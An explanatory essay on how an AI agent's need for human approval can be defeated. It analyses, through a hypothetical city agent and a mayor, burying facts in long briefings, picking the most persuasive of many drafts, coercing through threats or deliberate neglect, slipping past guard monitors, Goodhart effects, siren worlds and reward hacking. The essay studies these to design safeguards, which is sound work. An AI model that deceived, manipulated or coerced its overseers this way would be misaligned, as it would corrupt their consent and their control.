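A rule against pushing the approver's beliefs away from the truth forbids misleading statements but allows silence, because silence doesn't change her beliefs. To forbid silence as well, the rule has to require the agent to correct any false belief that matters to her decision. Somebody then has to decide which beliefs matter.

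Medical law has three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires whatever doctors usually mention. It would be of little use for an AI's plans, since no profession has a custom for describing an update that stops every car. The reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, which for the update would certainly include its effect on ambulances. The individual standard requires whatever this particular patient would want to know, however unusual her values are. An agent could meet this standard only with a detailed model of the mayor, and it could use the same model to work out how to manipulate her.

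Telling the mayor everything doesn't solve the problem either. According to the encyclopedia's article on consent, a form listing every serious risk can become too long for patients to understand. Suppose the agent's briefing contains 2,000 facts, one of which is that ambulances won't start, and the mayor has time to take in 20 of them. If she picks them at random, she has a 1% chance of seeing the one about the ambulances. An agent could therefore hide a fact from her by disclosing it along with 1,999 others.

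The difficulty grows when the AI acts through many tools and subordinate programs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts on such systems. A supervisor may see only the final output, although the important event happened much earlier, in a subtask or a call to an outside service. The AI may also give a confident account of what it did, which encourages people to trust it too readily. Jenkins and colleagues argue that real oversight requires the power to intervene, the authority to use it and an understanding of the situation, and that a person merely "in the loop" may have none of these.

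A good deception doesn't arouse suspicion. This is a weakness in some philosophers' proposal to replace full disclosure with easy access to information, which would let patients look up whatever they want if they suspect abuse. It would be safer to test the mayor's understanding before her approval counts. Someone other than the agent could write a few questions that she would have to answer correctly, such as "What happens if a resident has a heart attack on Monday?" The agent shouldn't see the questions in advance, or it could teach her only those answers.

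A person can give valid consent to something she knows she doesn't understand. Most of us let surgeons do things we couldn't explain, which is sensible because surgeons have a record, a licence and colleagues who can check their work. A mayor who tells an AI "I don't follow this, but go ahead" needs similar grounds for her trust.

### One message and several accounts of manipulation

Deception is only one way to spoil a yes. Suppose the agent wants to close a bridge to cars and sends the mayor this message at 11.40 on a Thursday night:

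"A seven-year-old died on Mill Bridge last March. His photograph is attached. Three of your four colleagues already support closing the bridge. You promised his parents that you would act. May I close it tonight?"

An AI agent that needs a woman's approval writes 1,000 drafts of its request and sends the one that, according to its model of her, is most likely to get a yes. Every sentence in it is true, and she draws no false conclusion from any of them. She feels awful after reading it and says yes. Many people would call this manipulation, but it is hard to say why.

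In an influential answer quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum say that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. But the mayor knows that the message is playing on her guilt. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to this account because they are hard not to notice. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warn that it fails for guilt trips.

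A defender of the account could reply that the influence is covert because she doesn't know about the 999 other drafts or why the message arrived so late. But by that standard nearly every AI message would be covert, since few people know how an AI chose its words. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably does require covertness, but admit that it is unclear what the person has to be unaware of. It could be how the system decides, its training or even its existence. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But the agent states its intention in the last line, and a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone doesn't hide hers either.

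Other accounts describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A strict version would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but not the message about the bridge, because the mayor thought about it. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational. It covers the photograph, which tells her nothing new, but it also covers gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and wearing a suit to a job interview.

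In the more promising versions, manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Whether the message is manipulative then depends on how dangerous the bridge is. If it is the most dangerous crossing in the city, the photograph draws the mayor's attention to the right place, but if it has had one death in thirty years while the ring road has six a year, the photograph draws her attention away from where more people are dying.

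This explains the guilt trip well, but it explains nagging less well. Suppose the mayor refuses, and the agent asks again every night for two weeks. By the end she has no false beliefs or misplaced feelings about the bridge and just wants to sleep. Noggle's recent "Mistake Account" covers this by counting weakness of will as another mistake, since she still thinks she should wait for the traffic survey but says yes anyway. It isn't clear that all pressure works like this, because a mayor might rationally decide that one bridge isn't worth more sleepless nights.

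It also matters whose standards count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer intends to do to the other person's attitudes. This definition fits Iago, who knows that Othello's jealousy is groundless. But an agent might honestly overestimate the danger of the bridge and so try to give the mayor what it considers a fitting level of alarm. Or it might have no view about how guilty she should feel.

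Carroll and colleagues propose a less demanding definition of intent for machines, in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The agent that compared 1,000 drafts clearly qualifies. A language model that wrote the same message because it had read thousands of charity appeals might not, even though the mayor would be in the same position. Carroll and colleagues also warn that an AI may represent the world in concepts quite unlike ours, so its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone's mind.

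*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests avoiding this problem by attributing intent to an AI based on its designers' aims, its users' aims or its foreseeable effects. The last option is similar to Michael Klenk's account, described in the encyclopedia, in which a manipulator is careless about whether the method of influence shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The agent ranked its drafts only by the chance of a yes, regardless of whether they gave the mayor a good reason to close the bridge. On this view, the agent was manipulative even if the winning draft happened to be fair.

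Of these accounts, Klenk's seems the most useful for an approval condition, because a designer can change how an agent ranks its drafts without deciding what the mayor ought to feel. The agent could choose the draft most likely to help her answer questions about the plan correctly.

An agent has to frame a plan somehow, since every message puts something first, but it may still be wrong to choose the frame for its effect. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to choose it when they hear about survival. The encyclopedia compares unavoidable framing to bumping into people in a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. A designer could make the agent give both figures and toss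 a coin for the order.

Perhaps nobody will ever find a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, and that no set of them is both necessary and sufficient. Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes we should say which feature of an influence we object to, and stop worrying about whether to call it manipulation. A designer following this advice could forbid requests late at night, appeals to personal promises and repeated requests after a refusal. These are good rules, but each blocks only one way of getting approval improperly, just as each extra clause in Yudkowsky's story about the burning building rules out only one bad outcome.

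### Threats, warnings and offers

The agent could also frighten the mayor. Most modern discussions of coercion start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified list of his conditions. Applied to the mayor, they say that the agent coerces her into approving a plan if all of the following are true:

- The agent wants to keep her from refusing.
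- It tells her that if she refuses, it will do something that makes refusing less attractive.
- She believes it.
- She doesn't refuse.
- Part of her reason is to avoid what it said it would do.

The statement "If you refuse, I will cut off the hospital's power" meets the second condition. "If you refuse to let me replace the old transformer, it will probably fail and the hospital will lose power" does not, because the agent wouldn't cause the failure. This is a warning that a good adviser should give. "If you approve my road plan, I will also replace the hospital's transformer" looks like an offer.

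A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so we need a baseline to tell them apart. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick considered two baselines, the normal course of events and the morally required one. They give different answers in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought we should use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required one, so the proposal is a threat.

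The agent's offer can work in the same way. Suppose the city has already made the agent responsible for the transformers, and the agent has neglected them for a year. Its promise to replace one is an offer when compared with the past year, but a threat to keep neglecting the transformers when compared with its duties.

An agent can also use neglect to turn a threat into a warning. If it lets the transformer decay and then tells the mayor that the hospital will lose power without the plan, its warning is accurate, and the outage will happen without any further action on its part. David Zimmerman described a similar problem with offers, which he thought could be coercive if the person making them blocks the alternatives, as when an employer offers someone badly paid work while preventing them from finding a job elsewhere. An agent that controls the consequences of refusal can make them as bad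 as it chooses before it asks for approval.

A designer therefore has to protect the null action as well as the conversation. A reasonable rule is that refusing a plan should leave the approver no worse off than if the agent had done its existing duties and never proposed the plan. This is a baseline in Nozick's sense, and critics have found problems with every general baseline. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Harry Frankfurt's case of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than usual, but he is making a poorer offer, not a threat. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* reports Alan Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and the right one depends on what is at issue. Here we want the mayor's answer to depend on the merits of the plan, so it should affect only whether the plan goes ahead.

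The rule shouldn't make an exception for small threats. Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's windows may be wrong without being serious enough to invalidate a contract. In medicine, however, a threat of even slight pain invalidates a patient's consent. Such a strict rule in contract law would let people use a minor threat as an excuse to escape a deal, but a city loses very little if its agent has to ask again without the threat.

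The rule also should not treat every desperate situation as coercion. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug has no decent alternative, but her consent to taking it is valid. Similarly, if evacuation is the only way to save a city's residents from a coming flood, the mayor can freely approve it, provided that the agent didn't cause the flood.

### Fear without a threat

Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she is running. She doesn't mention any consequence of declining, and there would be none, but he fears she will take less care of him if he does. Nozick's conditions don't apply because she hasn't announced a consequence. According to the encyclopedia's article on informed consent, many ethicists would still consider his consent involuntary, because the doctor has so much more power than he does and he can't be sure how she will use it.

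Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a milder case, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. They class this as manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion. The patient's agreement reflects his concern about the doctor's reaction more than his opinion of the drug.

Studies of psychiatric patients suggest that this kind of fear is common. *Voluntary in quotation marks*, an interview study of people who use mental health services, found that the pressure they felt depended on who was speaking, when and where, as well as on what was said. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, a review of earlier research, found that patients felt more coerced if they believed that refusing treatment would lead to forced admission or a visit from the police. Many studies also linked feeling coerced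 to threats that staff had actually made, but some found no connection.

An AI that ran a city's electricity, traffic and payroll would be in the doctor's position whenever it asked for anything. The mayor might wonder what it would do if she annoyed it, even if it had never hinted at retaliation and never would, so checking its messages for threats wouldn't reveal the problem.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to threats that pressure the will. On his account, as Kiener summarises it, one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do. This account is closer to the mayor's situation, but it still requires the powerful side to use its power. If merely having the power invalidated her approval, nobody could validly approve anything a sufficiently powerful AI proposed.

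It may be more practical to give the approvers less to fear. The council could vote by secret ballot, so the agent would never learn who had refused. Someone other than the agent could control the electricity and the payroll, or at least be able to take them over within minutes. Separate control of essential services is probably more important, because a secret ballot protects individual councillors but not the city as a whole.

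### Could an AI apply these definitions?

To keep an agent from spoiling the mayor's approval, a designer has to give the agent something to measure. One proposal is to compare the verdict she reaches after a message with the one she would have reached by thinking undisturbed, and to treat the message as more suspicious the further apart the two verdicts are.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. It measures changes in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can protect them. Measuring belief change makes sense in an experiment where the researchers have given the AI a hidden objective. It doesn't work as a general test for manipulation, because helpful messages change people's minds too.

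In the earlier example, a survey has shown that the ground for a footbridge is unstable. Suppose the mayor, who hasn't read the survey, has an 80% chance of approving the bridge if left alone. If she studied all the facts, the chance would be 5%.

| Message | Chance that she approves | Shift from her undisturbed verdict | Distance from her informed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 points | 75 points |
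| Clear summary of the survey | 10% | 70 points | 5 points |
| Flattering note about her legacy | 95% | 15 points | 90 points |
| False rumour that the builder is a criminal | 5% | 75 points | 0 points |

If we judge each influence by how far it moves her, the summary is almost as bad as the rumour, and the flattery looks fairly harmless. If we judge it instead by how close it leaves her to her informed verdict, the summary rightly does far better than the flattery. But the rumour then gets a perfect score, because it leads her to that verdict for a completely wrong reason. This measure also requires the agent to know her informed verdict, and an agent that knew it reliably would hardly need to ask her.

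"Undisturbed" is also difficult to define. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate how people's preferences would shift naturally without the influence of a recommender system, such as one that chooses videos for a website. But without that system, people could be shown random videos, the newest ones, a competitor's choices or no website at all, and they might become more polarised than with it. Even if the AI left the mayor's thinking undisturbed, her press officer, her rivals and the local newspaper would still influence it.

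Some researchers would avoid these choices by counting all deliberate influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn faster, which is useful only because it changes what students believe. They are more hopeful about asking people how they want to be influenced. Facebook, for example, could ask its users how much time they would like to spend there next month. Similarly, the mayor could decide at a calm moment, before the agent has had a chance to influence her judgement, that she wants every briefing to include the best case against the plan and no photographs of victims. Asking her afterwards whether she was happy with the influence is less reliable, because successful flattery usually leaves people happy.

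Another idea is to use a second AI as a guard. If the agent can predict that a message will lead the mayor into a mistake, an equally capable guard can presumably predict this too and warn her. Recognising a manipulative message should then take about as much skill as writing one. This argument is most convincing when the agent writes many drafts and picks the one with the strongest effect, because the guard can also estimate that effect.

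But the guard sees only the message the agent sent, not the 999 it rejected. It can tell that the message will make a yes more likely, but a sound argument for a good plan would do the same. Over time, it may notice that the messages push the mayor towards yes too often. If honest messages about a set of plans should do so about half the time, ten pushes towards yes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,024 tries. The guard could notice this too late if the first message was about the plan that stops every car. A more capable agent might also find ways to influence the mayor that the guard doesn't recognise.

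The guard's task is even harder when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the agent talks to the mayor for months about how to weigh the interests of future residents, and she gradually adopts an unusual moral view. The argument may contain a mistake that neither she nor the guard can find. A guard with a model of how she normally changes her mind could flag the new view as suspicious, but it would also flag a real moral discovery. If she rejected every view it flagged, she could change her mind only in ways the guard predicted.

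A designer may do better to test whether the mayor's answers still depend on the quality of the plans. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and a trial would reveal this failure. Suppose testers give the agent 100 sound plans and 100 seriously flawed ones, and tell it to seek approval for all of them. The mayor approves 85 of the sound plans and 10 of the flawed ones when the agent writes its briefings one way, and 97 and 94 when it writes them another way. The second set of briefings gets more approvals, but she is now only about 1.03 times as likely to approve a sound plan as a flawed one, compared with 8.5 times for the first.

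The trial doesn't require a definition of manipulation, because lies, omissions, guilt and fear would all lower that ratio if they made the mayor approve flawed plans more readily. But the testers have to know which plans are flawed, and the agent mustn't be able to tell the trial from its real work. Even a good ratio leaves some risk, since in the better case she still approved 10 of the 100 flawed plans.

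## How do harmful plans get through an approval condition?

An approver can be badly wrong about a plan even when nobody has lied to her, played on her feelings or frightened her. She may give a false approval because she is tired or hasn't thought of a side effect. Such mistakes may be rare, but an agent that searches a great many plans for the highest score can pick them out without trying to influence her.

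### One mistake in ten thousand

Suppose 100,000 plans for reducing a city's road deaths pass the condition, and ten of them are harmful and passed because of false approval. If the agent picked a plan at random, the chance of harm would be 0.01%. But it picks the plan with the highest utility, so the risk depends on whether one of the ten ranks first.

| Rank of the ten harmful plans on the task | Chance that the agent picks one |
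|---|---|
| Anywhere, because score and harm are unrelated | 0.01% |
| Scattered at random among the best 1,000 | 1% |
| The top ten places | 100% |

In the first case, the search does no extra damage. This could happen if the mayor's only mistake were to tick the wrong box on one form in ten thousand. In the last case, the agent chooses a harmful plan every time, even though 99.99% of the plans that pass are fine. So the argument that a powerful search will defeat the condition works only if plans that do well on the task are also more likely to fool the approver.

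When the agent predicts approval instead of asking, errors in its predictions can also let harmful plans through. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by about $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time, even though its estimates are right on average.

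A model of the mayor probably predicts her views on junctions well but predicts poorly what she would think of replacing every road sign with a radio beacon. With a penalty or lexicographic priority, the agent favours plans for which the model underestimates her objections, often strange ones. With a threshold, the risk grows with the number of plans the agent considers. If the model's estimate of her objections is wrongly low for one unacceptable plan in 1,000, an agent that considers ten unacceptable plans has about a 1% chance of letting one through, and an agent that considers 10,000 will let through about ten.

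The agent could sensibly give less weight to uncertain estimates. But it would then have to judge how uncertain each estimate is, and a wide search will also find plans for which that judgment is wrong.

### When do harmful plans score well?

Harmful plans often score well because the harm frees resources for whatever is being scored. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people care about several features, and more of one leaves less room for the others. The robot's objective includes only some of these features. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of the objective ends up at its minimum.

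One example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. A site with 5 of each has a total value of 20. An algorithm that counts only revenue and engagement can raise each to about 7.1 by letting the other two fall to zero. Its own score then rises from 10 to 14.1, while the site's total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

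The road agent scores better if fewer buses, vans and ambulances are on the road. The mayor will reject most plans that remove them, but the few she misses can make up a large share of the plans she approves. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 highest-scoring plans are harmful, and she spots the harm in 99% of those. She then approves about ten harmful plans along with the ten good ones, so about half of the highest-scoring plans left to the agent are harmful.

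A commenter on *when is goodhart catastrophic* objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out changes that improve several things at once, such as rebuilding a junction to make it both safer and faster. This is a fair criticism, but an agent that searches hard will use up such improvements, and further gains on its task will then have to make something else worse.

It also matters how common very large errors are. The essay treats a plan's score as its true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are as rare as in a bell curve, choosing the highest score still leads to excellent plans. But if huge errors are much more common than huge successes, selecting strongly for high scores mostly picks plans with huge errors, and the chosen plan is on average no better than a random one.

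Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent. When value and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true value of plans that score above a high bar m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse plans tend to be overrated more. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of score adds four-fifths of a point of true value on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for cases where a is greater than b, and the average then always rises with m. But with a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the same formula gives −m/6, so each extra point of score lowers the average true value by a sixth of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with larger errors in which raising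 the score drives the true value to its minimum.

When a harmful method is also the effective one and the approver overlooks that kind of harm, we should expect high-scoring plans to be more likely to be harmful and still get approved. Unfamiliar plans are especially worrying, because a very high score often requires an unusual method and the approver has little experience judging those. Careless slips by the approver are less worrying, because they are about as likely for a mediocre plan as for a brilliant one.

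### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who notice a harmful plan can forbid it, but the agent may then choose something very similar. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI built to make people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes clever enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise other drugs, and it plans to invent a new one, then to pay people to administer heroin, then to advertise heroin. After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and everything seems fine. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

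Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The AI searches for actions by their results, so whatever made heroin attractive also makes similar options attractive.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, we can safely forbid the centre square because we can check every other square.
- The AI has no exact definition of what people value. A chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of winning.

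A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real example involving Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, rule changes blocked the program's strategy and it found a similar one.

An approval condition does much better than a list of bans, because plans similar to a rejected one need approval too. A mayor who rejects an update that stops every car will also reject one that limits cars to walking pace. But a harmful plan can still get through if she doesn't understand its effects. Suppose the next update makes each car's automatic safety checks stricter. She approves it because it sounds responsible, and within a year most of the city's cars fail the checks and won't start. If her approval matched her values exactly, the nearest unblocked plan would be one she was glad to have.

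In the discussion below the Arbital page, Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises something minus an improvised penalty, because the approach looked doomed. Yudkowsky suspected that even approval-based designs would end up maximising something over a rich set of options once someone worked out the details.

### Futures that look good on inspection

In a more extreme thought experiment, an evil AI can affect the world only by designing possible futures for people to inspect, and it will faithfully bring about whichever one they choose. It designs a future that looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details that no inspector will reach. It can do this because a whole future contains far more detail than any inspection can cover.

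A search through all possible futures would find the terrible one even without the evil AI to design it, because it was already one of the possibilities. Alignment researchers call such a future a "siren world". They also worry about "marketing worlds", which rank highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. A city full of puppets that constantly announce how happy they are might get a better rating than a truly happy city, where people don't spend all day saying so.

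The form of the condition affects which of these the agent chooses. With a threshold, the agent gains nothing from a plan that looks better than it needs to, so it chooses a siren world only if the hidden harm helps with the task. With a penalty or lexicographic priority, every further reduction in predicted disapproval improves a plan's ranking, which pushes the search towards marketing worlds.

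A limited search may avoid both. Suppose one future in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren world. A random sample of 100 million futures would contain about 100 acceptable ones and have only a 0.01% chance of containing a siren world. People could also restrict the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the city produce about 33.6 million futures, so few that a siren world is unlikely to be among them. But the decisions can't include switching on another AI that searches for attractive futures.

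### Do constraints add up?

Adding rules may make an AI safer even if people can find a loophole in each one. Concluding from the loopholes that rules are hopeless assumes that the chance of an AI taking over stays high however many rules people add. If one rule reduces that chance from 99% to 90% and the next reduces it to 80%, adding rules is more like debugging a program. A real AI will also have bugs and gaps in its knowledge, so it may be unable to exploit a loophole that exists on paper, or may get around one rule but fail against several together.

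Defenders of this view recommend combining simple limits. The road agent's goal could be to prevent at most five deaths, within a year and for under €10 million, without causing any death. Seizing control of a city is hard, and doing it within a year without a single fatal accident is much harder. The limits only have to make a takeover a worse option than rebuilding junctions; they don't have to make it impossible.

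The cap on deaths prevented is especially useful because it weakens the link between harm and score. As before, rebuilding the junctions has an 80% chance of preventing 10 deaths and otherwise prevents 5, while stopping every car has a 95% chance of preventing 30 and otherwise prevents none. The agent gets no credit for deaths prevented beyond the cap.

| Cap | Score for rebuilding junctions | Score for stopping every car |
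|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 28.5 |
| 9 deaths | 8.2 | 8.55 |
| 5 deaths | 5 | 4.75 |

The agent prefers the junctions with a cap of 5 but not with a cap of 9, because stopping the cars is the more reliable way to reach 9. The cap has to be below about 6.7 to work here. Tight limits also make an AI less useful. For example, an AI that considers only the next minute can't plan a railway. Defenders reply that even a generous limit, such as a hundred years, removes most of what an AI could gain by conquering the universe.

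The two sides make different assumptions about how capable AIs will be. Defenders of constraints imagine an AI that could take over without the rules but isn't capable enough to do so while following them. They expect early powerful AIs to be in that range, since more capable ones are harder to build. Pessimists expect AIs to become more capable than that, perhaps quickly, and perhaps when people can no longer change the AIs' goals.

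Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful plans, so together they miss 0.1%. If the agent considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten get through. If a more capable agent considers 10 million, three more such checks keep the number at about ten. This supports defenders of the approval condition, since each tenfold increase in the search requires only one more check. But the miss rates don't multiply this way when the checks share a blind spot. Six officials who read the same misleading summary may catch very few harmful plans that one official would miss.

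Debugging also requires the bugs to appear while people can still fix them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that failures in which an optimiser works against its own measure are hard to observe until optimisation is powerful enough to produce them. In the happiness story, the AI behaved well after the last patch because it hadn't yet thought of anything worse. A long run of good behaviour is therefore better evidence about the tested AI than about a more capable successor.

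The case for constraints is also mainly about preventing takeover and extinction. Its defenders accept that an AI could obey all these rules and still do a great deal of ordinary damage. For example, an update could disable most cars without anyone seizing power.

### Permitting only known kinds of plan

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from kinds of plan that people have already permitted, instead of from everything they haven't forbidden. The city might permit new crossings, speed cameras and rebuilt junctions. The agent would have far fewer plans to search, and the mayor would know roughly what each involves. But the city would miss any good idea that nobody had put on the list, and somebody would have to define the permitted kinds. "Rebuilding a junction" might include closing three of its four roads. Arbital warns that a search can exploit mistakes in the definition of a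 conservative plan just as it exploits other mistakes.

Designers can train a model to imitate trusted people and limit how far the agent departs from it. Developers commonly do something similar when they train language models with rewards. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives a small probability to many actions that the trusted people would never take, because it can't rule them out. The agent can then take such an action every time without exceeding the limit. For example, a limit of 10 on the paper's scale lets the agent always take an action that the imitator would take only once in about 22,000 tries.

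"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that after a new event that is simple to describe, an agent can get nearly the maximum reward while staying quite close to an ideal imitator. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when another model rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With an allowance of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies became empty too. When a language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher's about 89% of the time. With an allowance of 10, the agent was less consistently silent, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who ignored the student so persistently.

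Their alternative is an agent that considers several plausible models of the trusted people and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance that a good official would stop all traffic is 2%, 1% and 0% under three models, the agent uses 0%. When the models disagree too much for the agent to act, it asks for help. If one of the models is correct, the agent will never do anything that the trusted people would never do.

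Nobody yet knows how to run this method efficiently, and it may prevent an AI from finding brilliant but unfamiliar solutions. Under an approval condition, an AI that asks for help also sends the mayor the strangest plans, the ones she is most likely to misjudge.

### Learning the general rule from examples

Designers could also give the AI examples of forbidden behaviour and let it work out the general rule. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one. The robot should have concluded that it shouldn't break any vases. More ambitiously, it might learn from rules about vases, cats, bleach and orders given while drunk that it shouldn't imprison small children.

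A commenter sees reason for optimism because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with a separate clause for each colour, so a network will probably learn the general version. Another commenter replies that this helps only when the rule we want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than any description of what they are trying to reward.

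Most examples that designers could use to teach an AI an approval condition fit both "choose plans that get a yes" and "choose plans that people would approve if they understood them." To teach the difference, designers need cases in which people said yes and later realized they had made a mistake. But designers can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Searching less hard

If choosing the highest-scoring plan tends to select plans that the condition passes by mistake, the agent could optimize less strongly. A satisficer takes the first plan that scores above a set threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring plans, such as the top 1%. Suppose again that ten of the 100,000 plans that pass are harmful and that those ten score highest.

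| How the agent chooses | Chance that the plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring plan | 100% |
| A random plan from the top 1% | 1% |
| A random plan from the top 10% | 0.1% |
| A random plan from the whole list | 0.01% |

The agent doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe. But the agent loses some performance, because it will usually miss the best honest plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says satisficers and quantilizers would probably lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safety measure. It describes training an AI to plan only a short way ahead as more promising.

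A designer might accept the lower performance for an agent that runs a city, but the protection also depends on how the agent's planner chose the plans on the list. If the planner had listed only the 1,000 highest-scoring plans, all ten harmful plans would be on that shorter list, and a random choice from its top 1% would always be harmful.

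## Whose approval counts as humanity's?

So far, the approver has mostly been one mayor. But the 2016 suggestion was to discard actions that humankind would not approve of, and people would disagree about which actions those are. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining about 8 billion verdicts into one.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the question of whose approval counts into three decisions: who counts, how to find out what they think, and how to combine their views. Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because an AI that asks people who should count already needs a list of people to ask. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

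### Everyone, or more than half?

The most cautious rule is unanimity, under which a single objection blocks a plan. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to an excellent plan, perhaps because they misread it or want something in return for approving it. About 8,000 people would object, and the plan would fail. For the plan to have an even chance of passing, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. The agent would therefore always take its null action, even though that wouldn't get unanimous approval either.

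Tolerating a few objections solves this problem but creates another. If a plan needs 99.99% approval, 8,000 objectors can't stop it, but the plan could also go ahead over the objections of 800,000 people it would kill, as long as nobody else objects.

A simple majority protects minorities even less. For example, a plan could send all of a city's lorries through one district. Nine in ten residents would gain 2 points of welfare each from quieter streets, and the one in ten who live in the district would lose 50 points each. The plan would pass with 90% approval, although it would lower average welfare by 3.2 points.

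One remedy is to take into account how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky wanted humanity's extrapolated volition to work this way, so that a strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. Baum objects that somebody would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Some people also refuse to trade some of their values for anything. If one person would never accept heavy pollution and another would never accept limits on driving, the AI may find two opposing preferences that are both infinitely strong.

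Another remedy is to limit how much a plan may harm anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the AI behaviour that maximises total welfare while keeping the harm to each person or group within a set limit. A limit of 10 points per resident rules out the lorry plan, however popular it is. The method assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as noise and travel time, so it requires a list of those features, which an approval condition was supposed to make unnecessary.

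Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if each question gets its own yes-or-no vote. A person who exaggerates still has only one vote. But separate votes can produce a result that most voters dislike.

### Winning every vote and losing the majority

Five residents vote on three parts of a road programme, which they consider equally important.

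| Resident | Bus lanes | Speed cameras | Night closures | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Each part passes by three votes to two. But residents 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with the result on two of the three parts, so most residents lose most of the votes. If the city put the whole programme to a single vote, it would fail by three to two. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The table follows an example in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025).

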